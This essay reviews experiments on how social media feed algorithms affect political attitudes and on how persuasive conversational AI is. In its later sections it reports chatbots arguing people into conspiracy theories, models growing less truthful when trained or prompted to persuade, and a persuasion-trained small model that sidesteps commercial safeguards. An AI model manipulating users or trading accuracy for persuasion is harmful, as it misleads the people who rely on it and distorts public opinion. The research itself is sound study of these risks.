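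Kramer and his coauthors argued that even an effect of 0.001 standard deviations would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. The arithmetic is correct, but a large total of tiny changes in wording doesn't mean the changes lasted, and the experiment doesn't show whether anyone's mood was different a month later.

The public outcry was over the paper's treatment of Facebook's terms of use as informed consent. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that a private company had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research, but was concerned that users might not have had a proper chance to consent or opt out. The later experiments on political attitudes recruited volunteers, which is fairer to the people involved, though volunteers are not typical users.

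### The 2020 election studies

By 2020 the main worry about feeds was political. Critics blamed them for affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with outside academics on experiments around that year's US presidential election. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the analysis, and the company could not block publication. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, still called the arrangement "independence by permission" because Meta decided whether such research could happen.

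One experiment replaced the usual ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed. Participants joined through invitations at the top of their feeds and agreed to complete up to five surveys, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, reported that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in affective polarisation, issue polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. They had expected the chronological feed to leave people knowing less about the campaign.

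A second experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a summary from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that this reduced political news in the feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31%. Participants knew less about the news as a result, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

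The third experiment tested the idea that people become more extreme in echo chambers, where they hear mostly from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) first measured how common echo chambers were. The median American user got 50% of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics and 15% from those on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources.

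The researchers then lowered the ranking of like-minded sources for about half of 23,377 users between late September and late December, which cut these sources from 54% of the feed to 36%. Participants engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded posts that remained. The researchers found no detectable effect on eight measures chosen in advance, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims, and could rule out changes of 0.12 SD or more. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero.

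This is strong evidence that the change did little, perhaps because it removed few political posts. A typical participant in the control group saw 143 posts a day from like-minded sources, and one in the treated group saw 92. But only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was political. At that rate, the treatment removed three or four political posts a day, and participants could still hear about politics from television and relatives.

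Nyhan and colleagues caution that participants had already used Facebook for years, so the experiment could not measure the effects of that earlier use. They also note that, for ethical reasons, they only reduced people's exposure to their own side, and that increasing it might have had a larger effect.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues raised a different objection in a letter to *Science*, which had published the study of chronological feeds. While the experiment was running, Meta introduced 63 emergency changes around the election to make untrustworthy news less visible. Bagchi and colleagues found that users then saw at least 24% less misinformation. The control group's algorithm was therefore showing less misinformation than usual, so the comparison may have made Facebook's normal ranking look less harmful than it was. *Science* did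 not correct the paper but published an editorial on why the context of such studies matters.

The critics are right that the study doesn't settle how Facebook's everyday algorithm affects attitudes. But it is much less clear that the everyday algorithm would have changed them detectably. Removing reshares cut untrustworthy content even more than the emergency measures did, also with no detectable effect on attitudes. The objection also matters less for the experiment on like-minded sources, because the two groups' feeds remained very different throughout.

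### Extremist videos and divisive posts

YouTube had a worse reputation than Facebook for making people extreme. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described in *The New York Times* how its autoplay led her from videos of Donald Trump's rallies to white supremacist ones. Others cited such cases to support claims like Russell's. In a 2020 study, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues analysed more than 72 million comments on videos from 349 channels. Many people who had commented only on milder channels later commented on far-right ones, but the researchers could not tell from the comments whether YouTube's recommendations caused the change.

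Later studies found little sign that they did. Annie Chen and colleagues recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and found that about 6% watched any video from an extremist channel. A small group did most of the viewing. They already scored high on racial resentment and hostility towards women, and they often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to people who didn't subscribe.

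In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues published a test of YouTube's recommendations that used automated accounts with the viewing histories of real users. Some accounts then kept copying what the user had watched, while others followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. The accounts that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had chosen, especially when those users watched a lot of partisan material. When an account switched to moderate videos, the recommendations beside each video lost their partisan slant after about 30 videos.

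Both studies took place after YouTube changed its system in 2019 to recommend less "borderline" content. The company claimed that this cut Americans' viewing of such content through recommendations by 70%. Tufekci and the later researchers may therefore both be right, since she was describing YouTube in 2018, before the change, but nobody outside the company can now rerun the old algorithm to check.

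Experiments with automated accounts can't measure changes in opinion, so Naijia Liu and colleagues built an imitation of YouTube for real people to use. In experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, published in 2025, they varied how slanted the recommendations were on subjects such as gun control. The recommendations affected what people watched but had little effect on their views. However, the sessions were short, and the participants knew they were in a study.

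Smitha Milli and colleagues studied milder but more common material. In February 2023 they collected the top posts that Twitter's algorithm chose for about 800 users and the posts those users would have seen in a chronological feed, then asked the users for their reactions to each post. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users said the algorithm's political posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. This supports the first link in the chain, since the proxy objective differed from what users wanted. It provides little evidence about the fourth, because users were describing their reactions to posts they had just read.

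Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested whether hostile or undemocratic posts change how people feel about their political opponents. Their browser extension intercepted the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers during the 2024 presidential campaign and used a language model to find posts that expressed contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. The extension moved these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others. After ten days, seeing fewer of them had made people about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and seeing more had made people about two degrees colder.

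The experiment, published in 2025, was the first to show that re-ranking posts on a real platform could change affective polarisation. It also bears on Nyhan's worry about increasing and decreasing exposure, because the two had effects of about equal size. Ten days is too short to learn much about lasting change, and the extension selected posts for their hostility, which no platform is known to do directly.

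### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the ranking X was using, whereas Piccardi's team had designed its own. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following", so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without needing the company's permission.

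In July 2023, the researchers used the polling firm YouGov to recruit Americans who were active on X at least several times a month. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, so some people in each starting group switched feeds and the rest did not. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 also completed the last. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The published effects compare people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it.

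The effects below are in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where the paper reports them. For attitudes to policy and news, a positive figure means a more conservative or pro-Kremlin position.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 |
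| Seeing the criminal investigations of Trump as unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |

Switching the algorithmic feed off had no statistically significant effects. The effect of switching it on was modest. For example, 25% of those who moved to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

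The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. However, the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably. Participants did not become noticeably more Republican. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is harder to change in a few weeks than an opinion about something in the news.

As with Facebook's algorithm in the Meta studies, X's algorithm did not detectably change affective polarisation in either direction. The new finding concerns opinions on particular issues, and it came from switching an algorithm on, which was not part of the Meta experiments.

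### How following accounts could keep an effect going

To see what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers offered participants extra money to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. A language model classified the posts. The algorithmic feeds contained more conservative posts than the chronological ones (17.1% against 14.6%), more posts from political activists (27% against 22%) and fewer posts from news organisations (11% against 27%). Posts in the algorithmic feeds also had nearly five times as many likes on average.

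Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds, partly because 46% of the participants were Democrats, so the algorithm did not surround people with conservative opinion. The size of the change in content also doesn't neatly predict whose views changed. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, whose views hardly changed, and only from 52.4% to 54.2% for everyone else. The explanation may be that people are easier to persuade of things they already half believe.

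The researchers also checked the accounts followed by the 2,387 participants who shared their usernames. The share of conservative political activists among these accounts was 0.18 SD higher (0.05 to 0.32) for people whose algorithm had been switched on than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. The share of liberal accounts did not change significantly. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts people followed.

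This matters because the chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts. If the algorithm introduces a user to an activist and she follows him, she will still see his posts after returning to the chronological feed. The extension recorded both feeds, so the researchers could check for this effect. The share of conservative posts in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. That is an increase of 60%, although only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and presumably only about a quarter of them had started on the chronological feed.

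The same process could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. Long-standing users of the algorithmic feed have already followed accounts it promoted, and they still see posts from those accounts on the chronological feed. The process would also fit the finding that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation, because deactivation also removes posts from followed accounts.

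### Whether the shift on X lasts

The paper's abstract describes "persistent effects" on political attitudes. This is the finding from the X experiment most relevant to the claim about lasting change, but it also has the weakest evidence. Nobody in the trial switched the algorithm on and then off again. The people whose views moved were still using the algorithmic feed when they took the final survey, so the results don't show whether the change would last after they stopped using it.

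The argument for persistence depends on the other group, which had used the algorithm before the trial and then spent seven weeks without it. Their views didn't move back to the left. The confidence interval, calculated from the published P value, runs from about 0.03 SD to the left to 0.06 SD to the right, so a reversal of 0.12 SD is very unlikely. If the algorithm had earlier moved these people to the right, most of that shift remained after seven weeks without it.

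But they may never have moved in the first place. Those who had actively chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated, and more likely to be white and to use X for serious news than those in the other group. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got much the same results. They acknowledge that they couldn't adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a new one. The University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a press release from Hodler's employer, omits this caution and says that continued following "explains the asymmetry", while the paper says only that it helps to explain it.

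Another comparison from the published figures gives some support to the researchers' account. Among people who stayed on the chronological feed, 33% had an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, compared with 41% of those switched to the algorithm and 41% of those who had been on it all along. On the Trump investigations, the figures were 20%, 25% and 23%, in the same order. After seven weeks, newcomers to the algorithm had apparently caught up with established users, as one would expect if it moved everyone by a similar amount and then had no further effect. However, two groups that differed beforehand could also have ended up level by chance.

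If that reading is correct, it is good news in one respect, because the effect would level off within a couple of months. But in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Celia Díaz Catalán, a sociologist at the Complutense University of Madrid who was not involved in the study, said it was unknown whether the effect would strengthen or fade over the long term.

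The proposed mechanism is also easy to undo. Unfollowing an account takes seconds, and if the shift in opinion depends on a steady supply of posts from activists, it might fade once those posts stop. The shift would then be far from irreversible, though it would persist in practice because few people remove accounts they follow. A better trial would switch the algorithm on for everyone and then off for a random half. For some of that half, it could also unfollow every account they had added in the meantime. If opinions reverted only in this last group, the followed accounts were maintaining the effect. If opinions didn't revert there either, the change no longer depended on the feed.

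Engagement algorithms do not necessarily push people to the right. Walter Quattrociocchi, who studies online networks at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that X's algorithm promoted whatever was most engaging, which in America in 2023 was more conservative content. He said it might favour other politics elsewhere. Elon Musk's ownership alone does not explain the tilt, since Ferenc Huszár and colleagues found in 2022 that, before Musk bought the company, Twitter's ranking already amplified right-leaning politicians in most of the countries they examined. X has changed its ranking several times since the experiment.

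### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

If long-time users of a platform still respond to a different feed, the old feed's effects on them were not final. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested this on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. They held a competition for feed designs that might reduce hostility between parties, selected three entries and added two designs of their own. A browser extension applied the five designs to volunteers' feeds between September 2024 and February 2025.

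Two of the designs only reordered posts. One promoted posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and the other did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third design replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. A fourth replaced them with posts that contradicted stereotypes, such as a liberal figure taking a conservative position. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum. A control group kept the platforms' own rankings.

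The final sample had 9,386 people, including 2,729 in the control group. Averaged over all five designs, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues point out that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades, so the reduction equals roughly two and a half years of growth, which sounds larger than 0.027 SD but describes the same result.

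The evidence for even this small effect is only moderately strong. The researchers had specified ten main outcomes in advance, and polarisation was one of three that changed significantly. If none of the designs had any effect and the tests were independent, ten tests at the 5% level would still have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

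But all five designs had estimates in the same direction, and two had significant effects on their own, the one that added news (−0.044 SD) and the one that demoted outrage (−0.042 SD). The result is also close to Piccardi's, and to that of a 2021 experiment in which Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other political side and found a reduction of about 0.03 SD. It is well within the range of effects that Nyhan's experiment could not rule out. The most reasonable conclusion is that a different feed can make long-standing users slightly less hostile to their political opponents.

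The designs did not significantly affect support for political violence, empathy for opponents or well-being. People reported slightly worse experiences online, mainly under the designs that added news or challenged stereotypes. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes. A company therefore might not lose much by adopting such a ranking, and X's own ranking may not have been the best at keeping people on X.

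Stray and colleagues call the changes sustainable because a platform could run these algorithms indefinitely. But the last survey took place while the extension was still active, and nobody measured whether the hostility returned after participants removed the extension. Technical problems also delayed the start of some designs, so treatment lasted six months at most.

### Effects that trials on individuals can miss

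The extension worked only on desktop computers, and participants presumably still saw their normal feeds on their phones, where most social media use takes place. That alone would make the measured effect smaller than the true effect. Any experiment that changes a few thousand feeds on a platform with hundreds of millions of users will probably also miss part of what an algorithm does.

One is that users influence each other. If a treated participant becomes less hostile and shares fewer angry posts, the benefit goes to her friends, who are almost certainly not in the experiment. Her own feed still contains everything that untreated people are posting. Suppose that changing one person's feed shifts that person's hostility by $d$, and that each person also moves by a fraction $m$ of the average change among everyone else. If the platform changed the feed for all its users, the total shift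 $D$ would be:

$$D=d+mD\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{d}{1-m}$$

If the direct effect $d$ is 0.03 SD, the platform-wide effect $D$ would be 0.06 SD with $m$ at 0.5 and 0.15 SD with $m$ at 0.8. Nobody has a good estimate of $m$ for political hostility, so we can't use the formula to infer a large platform-wide effect from a small direct one. Still, a trial on individuals measures $d$, while the argument about society concerns $D$. This is true for both harmful and helpful algorithms.

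Rankings can also pass influence from one user to another. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) studied a simple news site where each click raises an article in the rankings for later readers. Readers can highlight an article, which is similar to liking or sharing it, and the site can give highlights extra weight. In the strongest setting, a click adds 1 point to an article's popularity and a highlighted click adds 101. The site can also keep separate rankings for left-wing, centrist and right-wing readers.

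An invented example shows what happens. Of 100 right-wing readers, 80 are moderates who click on a moderate article and highlight it 5% of the time. The other 20 have extreme views, click on an extreme article and highlight it 25% of the time. If only clicks count, the moderate article wins by 80 points to 20. With the reward for highlights, the scores are:

$$\text{moderate}=76+4\times 101=480\qquad\text{extreme}=15+5\times 101=520$$

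Because of 20 readers, the extreme article now comes first for all 100. People mostly click on what is near the top, so some of the moderates will read it.

D'Ignazi and colleagues used a first experiment to estimate how people behave, and it confirmed that those with more extreme views engaged more actively. They then ran simulations and a second experiment, in which each person's clicks and highlights changed the list of articles shown to the next person. Compared with a neutral ranking, combining separate rankings with a heavy reward for highlights led people to more extreme articles and pushed left-wing and right-wing readers further apart in what they read. The experiment measured what people read and did not test whether their opinions changed. It also used a very large reward, so it is better evidence of how the process works than of how strong it is on any real platform.

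An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds would partly miss this, because both groups choose from posts that the same active minority has already made popular. Moving one moderate reader to a gentler ranking does not change that minority's influence on everyone else.

Ranking may matter even more through its effect on what people write. Politicians, journalists and full-time creators learn which kinds of posts the algorithm promotes and produce more of them. An internal Facebook report, leaked by Frances Haugen and described by *The Wall Street Journal* in 2021, covered how European political parties had reacted to the 2018 change that gave more weight to comments and reshares. One Polish party's staff estimated that the change had led them to go from an even split between positive and negative posts to 80% negative. This is the party's own account, and a party that chose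 to run a negative campaign would have a reason to blame the algorithm. But if the account is even partly true, people in both the treatment and control groups of every later Facebook experiment were reading posts that the algorithm had already made more negative.

A platform could measure more of these effects by assigning whole cities or groups of friends to different rankings. Even then, a politician with a national audience would write for the ranking that most voters had. To measure how politicians respond to a new ranking, the platform would have to change the feed for a whole country and compare what its politicians posted before and after.

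## Persuasion by conversational AI

Unlike a feed, which can only choose among existing posts, a chatbot can write its own arguments and answer objections. Researchers worried about this before chatbots were very good at it. In 2021 Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, published *Risks from AI persuasion* on the web forum LessWrong. She doubted that AI would easily change people's minds in a few minutes, because political canvassing seemed to have very small effects and evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to manipulate anyone. But she thought a shortage of personal attention was limiting persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than leaflets do, and AI might be able to provide every voter with a charming, opinionated friend, which no campaign can do.

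Barnes imagined two AI products that could persuade people. One was a companion that users grow attached to over several months, until it influences them about as much as an opinionated partner would. The other was an assistant so reliable on everyday matters that people also trust it on questions they can't check, and let it filter their news. She gave each a 30% chance of becoming possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, but called these numbers "very made-up". She also pointed out that the effect of a single conversation doesn't have to be permanent, as long as people come back before it wears off.

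In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside, both at Yale, gave the example of a virtual romantic partner that asks what the user thought of an election debate, then steers the conversation to cast doubt on one of the candidates. They expected power to shift towards whoever had the most money, data and AI expertise, and warned that highly persuasive systems could contribute to humanity losing control of its own future.

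Both forecasts depend heavily on long relationships. The main experiments since then have mostly tested a single conversation with a stranger.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In an early and encouraging study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory described the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories resist facts because they meet emotional needs. The result suggests that earlier corrections often failed because the facts they offered were too general.

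The effect doesn't seem to depend on special respect for machines. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the method also works on people who think they are talking to a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) concluded that its chatbots worked even though people recognised them as AI.

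The same ability can spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested models arguing for and against conspiracy theories, and found that people were not inherently more resistant to the misleading arguments. However, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued against a theory. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect.

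Later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, which is direct evidence that people can be argued out of a false belief they have just acquired from a chatbot. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and one newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards depend on whoever controls the model choosing to use them.

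### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Many people expected the main danger of persuasive AI to be its use of personal data. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people take part in short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics.

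GPT-4 with this information raised the odds that people would agree more with their opponent by 81% (95% interval 26% to 161%), compared with a human opponent who lacked it. If we ignore ties, odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64% of comparisons. Without the information, its advantage over humans was not statistically significant. Part of the 81% difference arose because people in the other debates tended to become more convinced of the side they had been told to argue.

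Larger experiments suggest that this kind of personalisation adds little. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to each reader. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one.

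The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. Personalisation increased the shift in opinion by only 0.43 points on average. But none of these experiments gave a model anything like a year of someone's private conversations, so they don't show how persuasive an assistant with that information could be.

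Model size mattered more. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o, which were probably the same size and differed in their later training, were 3.5 points apart, slightly more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Hackenburg and his coauthors also trained for persuasion directly, much as Barnes had predicted. She had estimated that \$100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people reported whether a system had changed their minds. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would change a person's opinion most. The chatbot then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted score. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly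 level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points, but the result for the small model means that someone with little computing power could get around large companies' safeguards.

Of the eight instructions, the one that made the model most persuasive was to provide facts and evidence. With it, the model was 27% more persuasive than when told only to be as persuasive as it could. Appealing to people's moral values made the model less persuasive than that general instruction to persuade.

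The models often became less accurate as they made more factual claims. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%, possibly because a model told to supply many facts runs out of good ones. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make things up did not increase its effect. In the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the estimated shift in opinion was 15.9 points on average and 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Training a system on a proxy objective such as changing minds can make it less truthful even if nobody wants it to lie.

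### Conversations before elections

How people vote might be harder to change than their opinions about policies, which are often loosely held. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by around two to three points on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was larger among people who had opposed that candidate, and when the model discussed policies rather than personality.

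The researchers ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect in the ballot measure experiment was over ten points. Across countries, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told all of them to stick to the facts.

Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This makes the result more impressive, since they had reason to be on guard. But they had also agreed to have the conversation, which most voters would probably prefer not to do.

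### Against debating champions and professional canvassers

These studies left open whether chatbots were better than people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six AI models with several groups of people, who earned bonuses for persuading well. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policy issues that everyone would argue about and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The laypeople in the second row of the table below had placed in roughly the top 10% of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 contestants. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

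Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The effects are in points on a 0-to-100 scale, relative to a conversation about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

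The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their effect afterwards was 9.7 points, the largest of any human group, but the improvement was not statistically significant and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

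AI appears to have won mainly because it wrote faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

The chat software probably increased this advantage, because human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. The canvassers also could not use their voices or faces. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about text chat, but it does not show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a good canvasser on a doorstep.

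A final experiment measured behaviour as well as opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a canvasser. However, giving away part of an unexpected pound is a much smaller decision than changing a vote or setting up a monthly payment.

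### How much of the effect lasts

Several of these teams contacted their participants again, so there is better evidence on persistence here than for feeds or shopping assistants.

| Subject of the conversation | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories (2024) | 2 months | Nearly all |
| British policy issues (2025) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| US presidential candidates (2025) | 1 month | About a third |
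| British policy issues (2026) | 10 months (median) | 14% |
| Donations to charity (2026) | 4.5 months | None detectable |

The conspiracy result stands out because Costello and colleagues found that the effect persisted undiminished, as Nieman Lab reported. Perhaps a specific rebuttal permanently discredits the evidence someone relied on. People who change their minds about immigration or taxes, by contrast, keep hearing from the other side.

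In the ten-month follow-up, 2,782 people rated the policy issues again. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The follow-up was not preregistered, but return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human.

If 40% of an effect survived each month, only about 0.01% would survive ten months (0.4¹⁰), far less than the 14% the researchers found. The 40% and 14% figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of a shift in opinion fades quickly and a small part lasts much longer. That small part is an example of the fourth link in the chain, persistence after exposure ends. It comes from a single conversation with a median length of 14 minutes. Nothing suggests it is irreversible, and a conversation with someone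 on the other side might well remove it.

### Reasons to expect small effects on society

Political scientists have long known that campaigns rarely change votes. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaign methods such as letters, phone calls and visits. Their best estimate was that these methods had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Researchers sometimes found an effect if the contact came months before the election and they measured it straight away, but the effect had worn off by election day.

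Kalla and Broockman found that campaigning had larger effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party. Lin likewise found a small effect on support for Harris and Trump and a large one on the psychedelics measure. AI persuasion may therefore have the same limits as earlier campaigning.

Chatbots are not always more persuasive than older methods. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which 5,267 people either talked to a chatbot or watched a 30- to 60-second campaign video about immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage. The two were about equally persuasive. Hackenburg and Tappin's team had found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The results may differ because a professional video is more persuasive than 200 words of text.

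Hugo Mercier, a French cognitive scientist, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people would have evolved to stop listening to others if believing them had usually left listeners worse off. In his view, communication survived because people compare what they hear with what they already believe, consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the arguments. He thinks people more often reject good information than accept bad information, and that most propaganda fails unless its audience already agrees with it.

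There is some support for this in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, where ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. Mercier's theory is also consistent with the success of the conspiracy experiments, because it predicts that people will respond to good arguments.

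It is harder to reconcile with the 2026 experiments, in which accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a partner's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up. People may be good at judging a neighbour whose reputation depends on telling the truth, but much worse at judging 37 claims in 15 minutes from a stranger with no reputation to lose. Participants might have done better with time to look things up or a friend to ask.

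Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in 2025 that fears about AI and elections were overblown. Commentators had predicted that generative AI would disrupt the many elections of 2024, but there was little sign that it had changed any result. Simon and Altay pointed out that voters already have more political content than they can read, so producing more of it doesn't mean anyone will see it. People who seek out misleading content also tend to agree with it already.

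This is good evidence about the 2024 elections but weaker evidence about later ones. Much of the alarm that year concerned fake images and mass-produced articles, which people can scroll past. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and Wagner's team, political campaigns were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

### From one conversation to a whole electorate

To see how a large effect in a study could become a small one in an election, suppose that a campaign's chatbot shifts people's support by 10 points. The campaign gets 5% of voters to have the same conversation, and 40% of the shift is left on election day. The average shift across the electorate is:

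$$10\times 0.05\times 0.40=0.2\text{ points}$$

A shift on a scale of support doesn't convert directly into votes, since someone who moves from 20 to 30 will still vote for the other side. If it did, 0.2% of voters would switch candidates, changing the margin by 0.4 percentage points. That is more than Joe Biden's margin in Georgia or Arizona in 2020, but it would not change the result of most elections.

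Changing one input at a time shows what would make the result large:

| Change to the example | Average shift across the electorate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| The conversation shifts people by 16 points | 0.32 |
| The whole shift lasts until election day | 0.5 |
| The conversation reaches half of all voters | 2.0 |

Reach has by far the most room to grow. More persuasive models or more durable effects would help a campaign, but neither could raise the total tenfold from this starting point without an extraordinary change in how people respond. The experiments also provide the least evidence about reach, because researchers paid their participants to talk. A campaign would have to interest people who don't follow politics in discussing housing policy for fifteen minutes.

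Rival campaigns may cancel out each other's effects if they have similar technology and similar access to voters. If the opposing campaign reaches another 5% of voters with an equally good chatbot, the average shift is zero, and if it reaches 4%, the shift is 0.04 points. Even with an average shift of zero, two groups of voters could move further apart.

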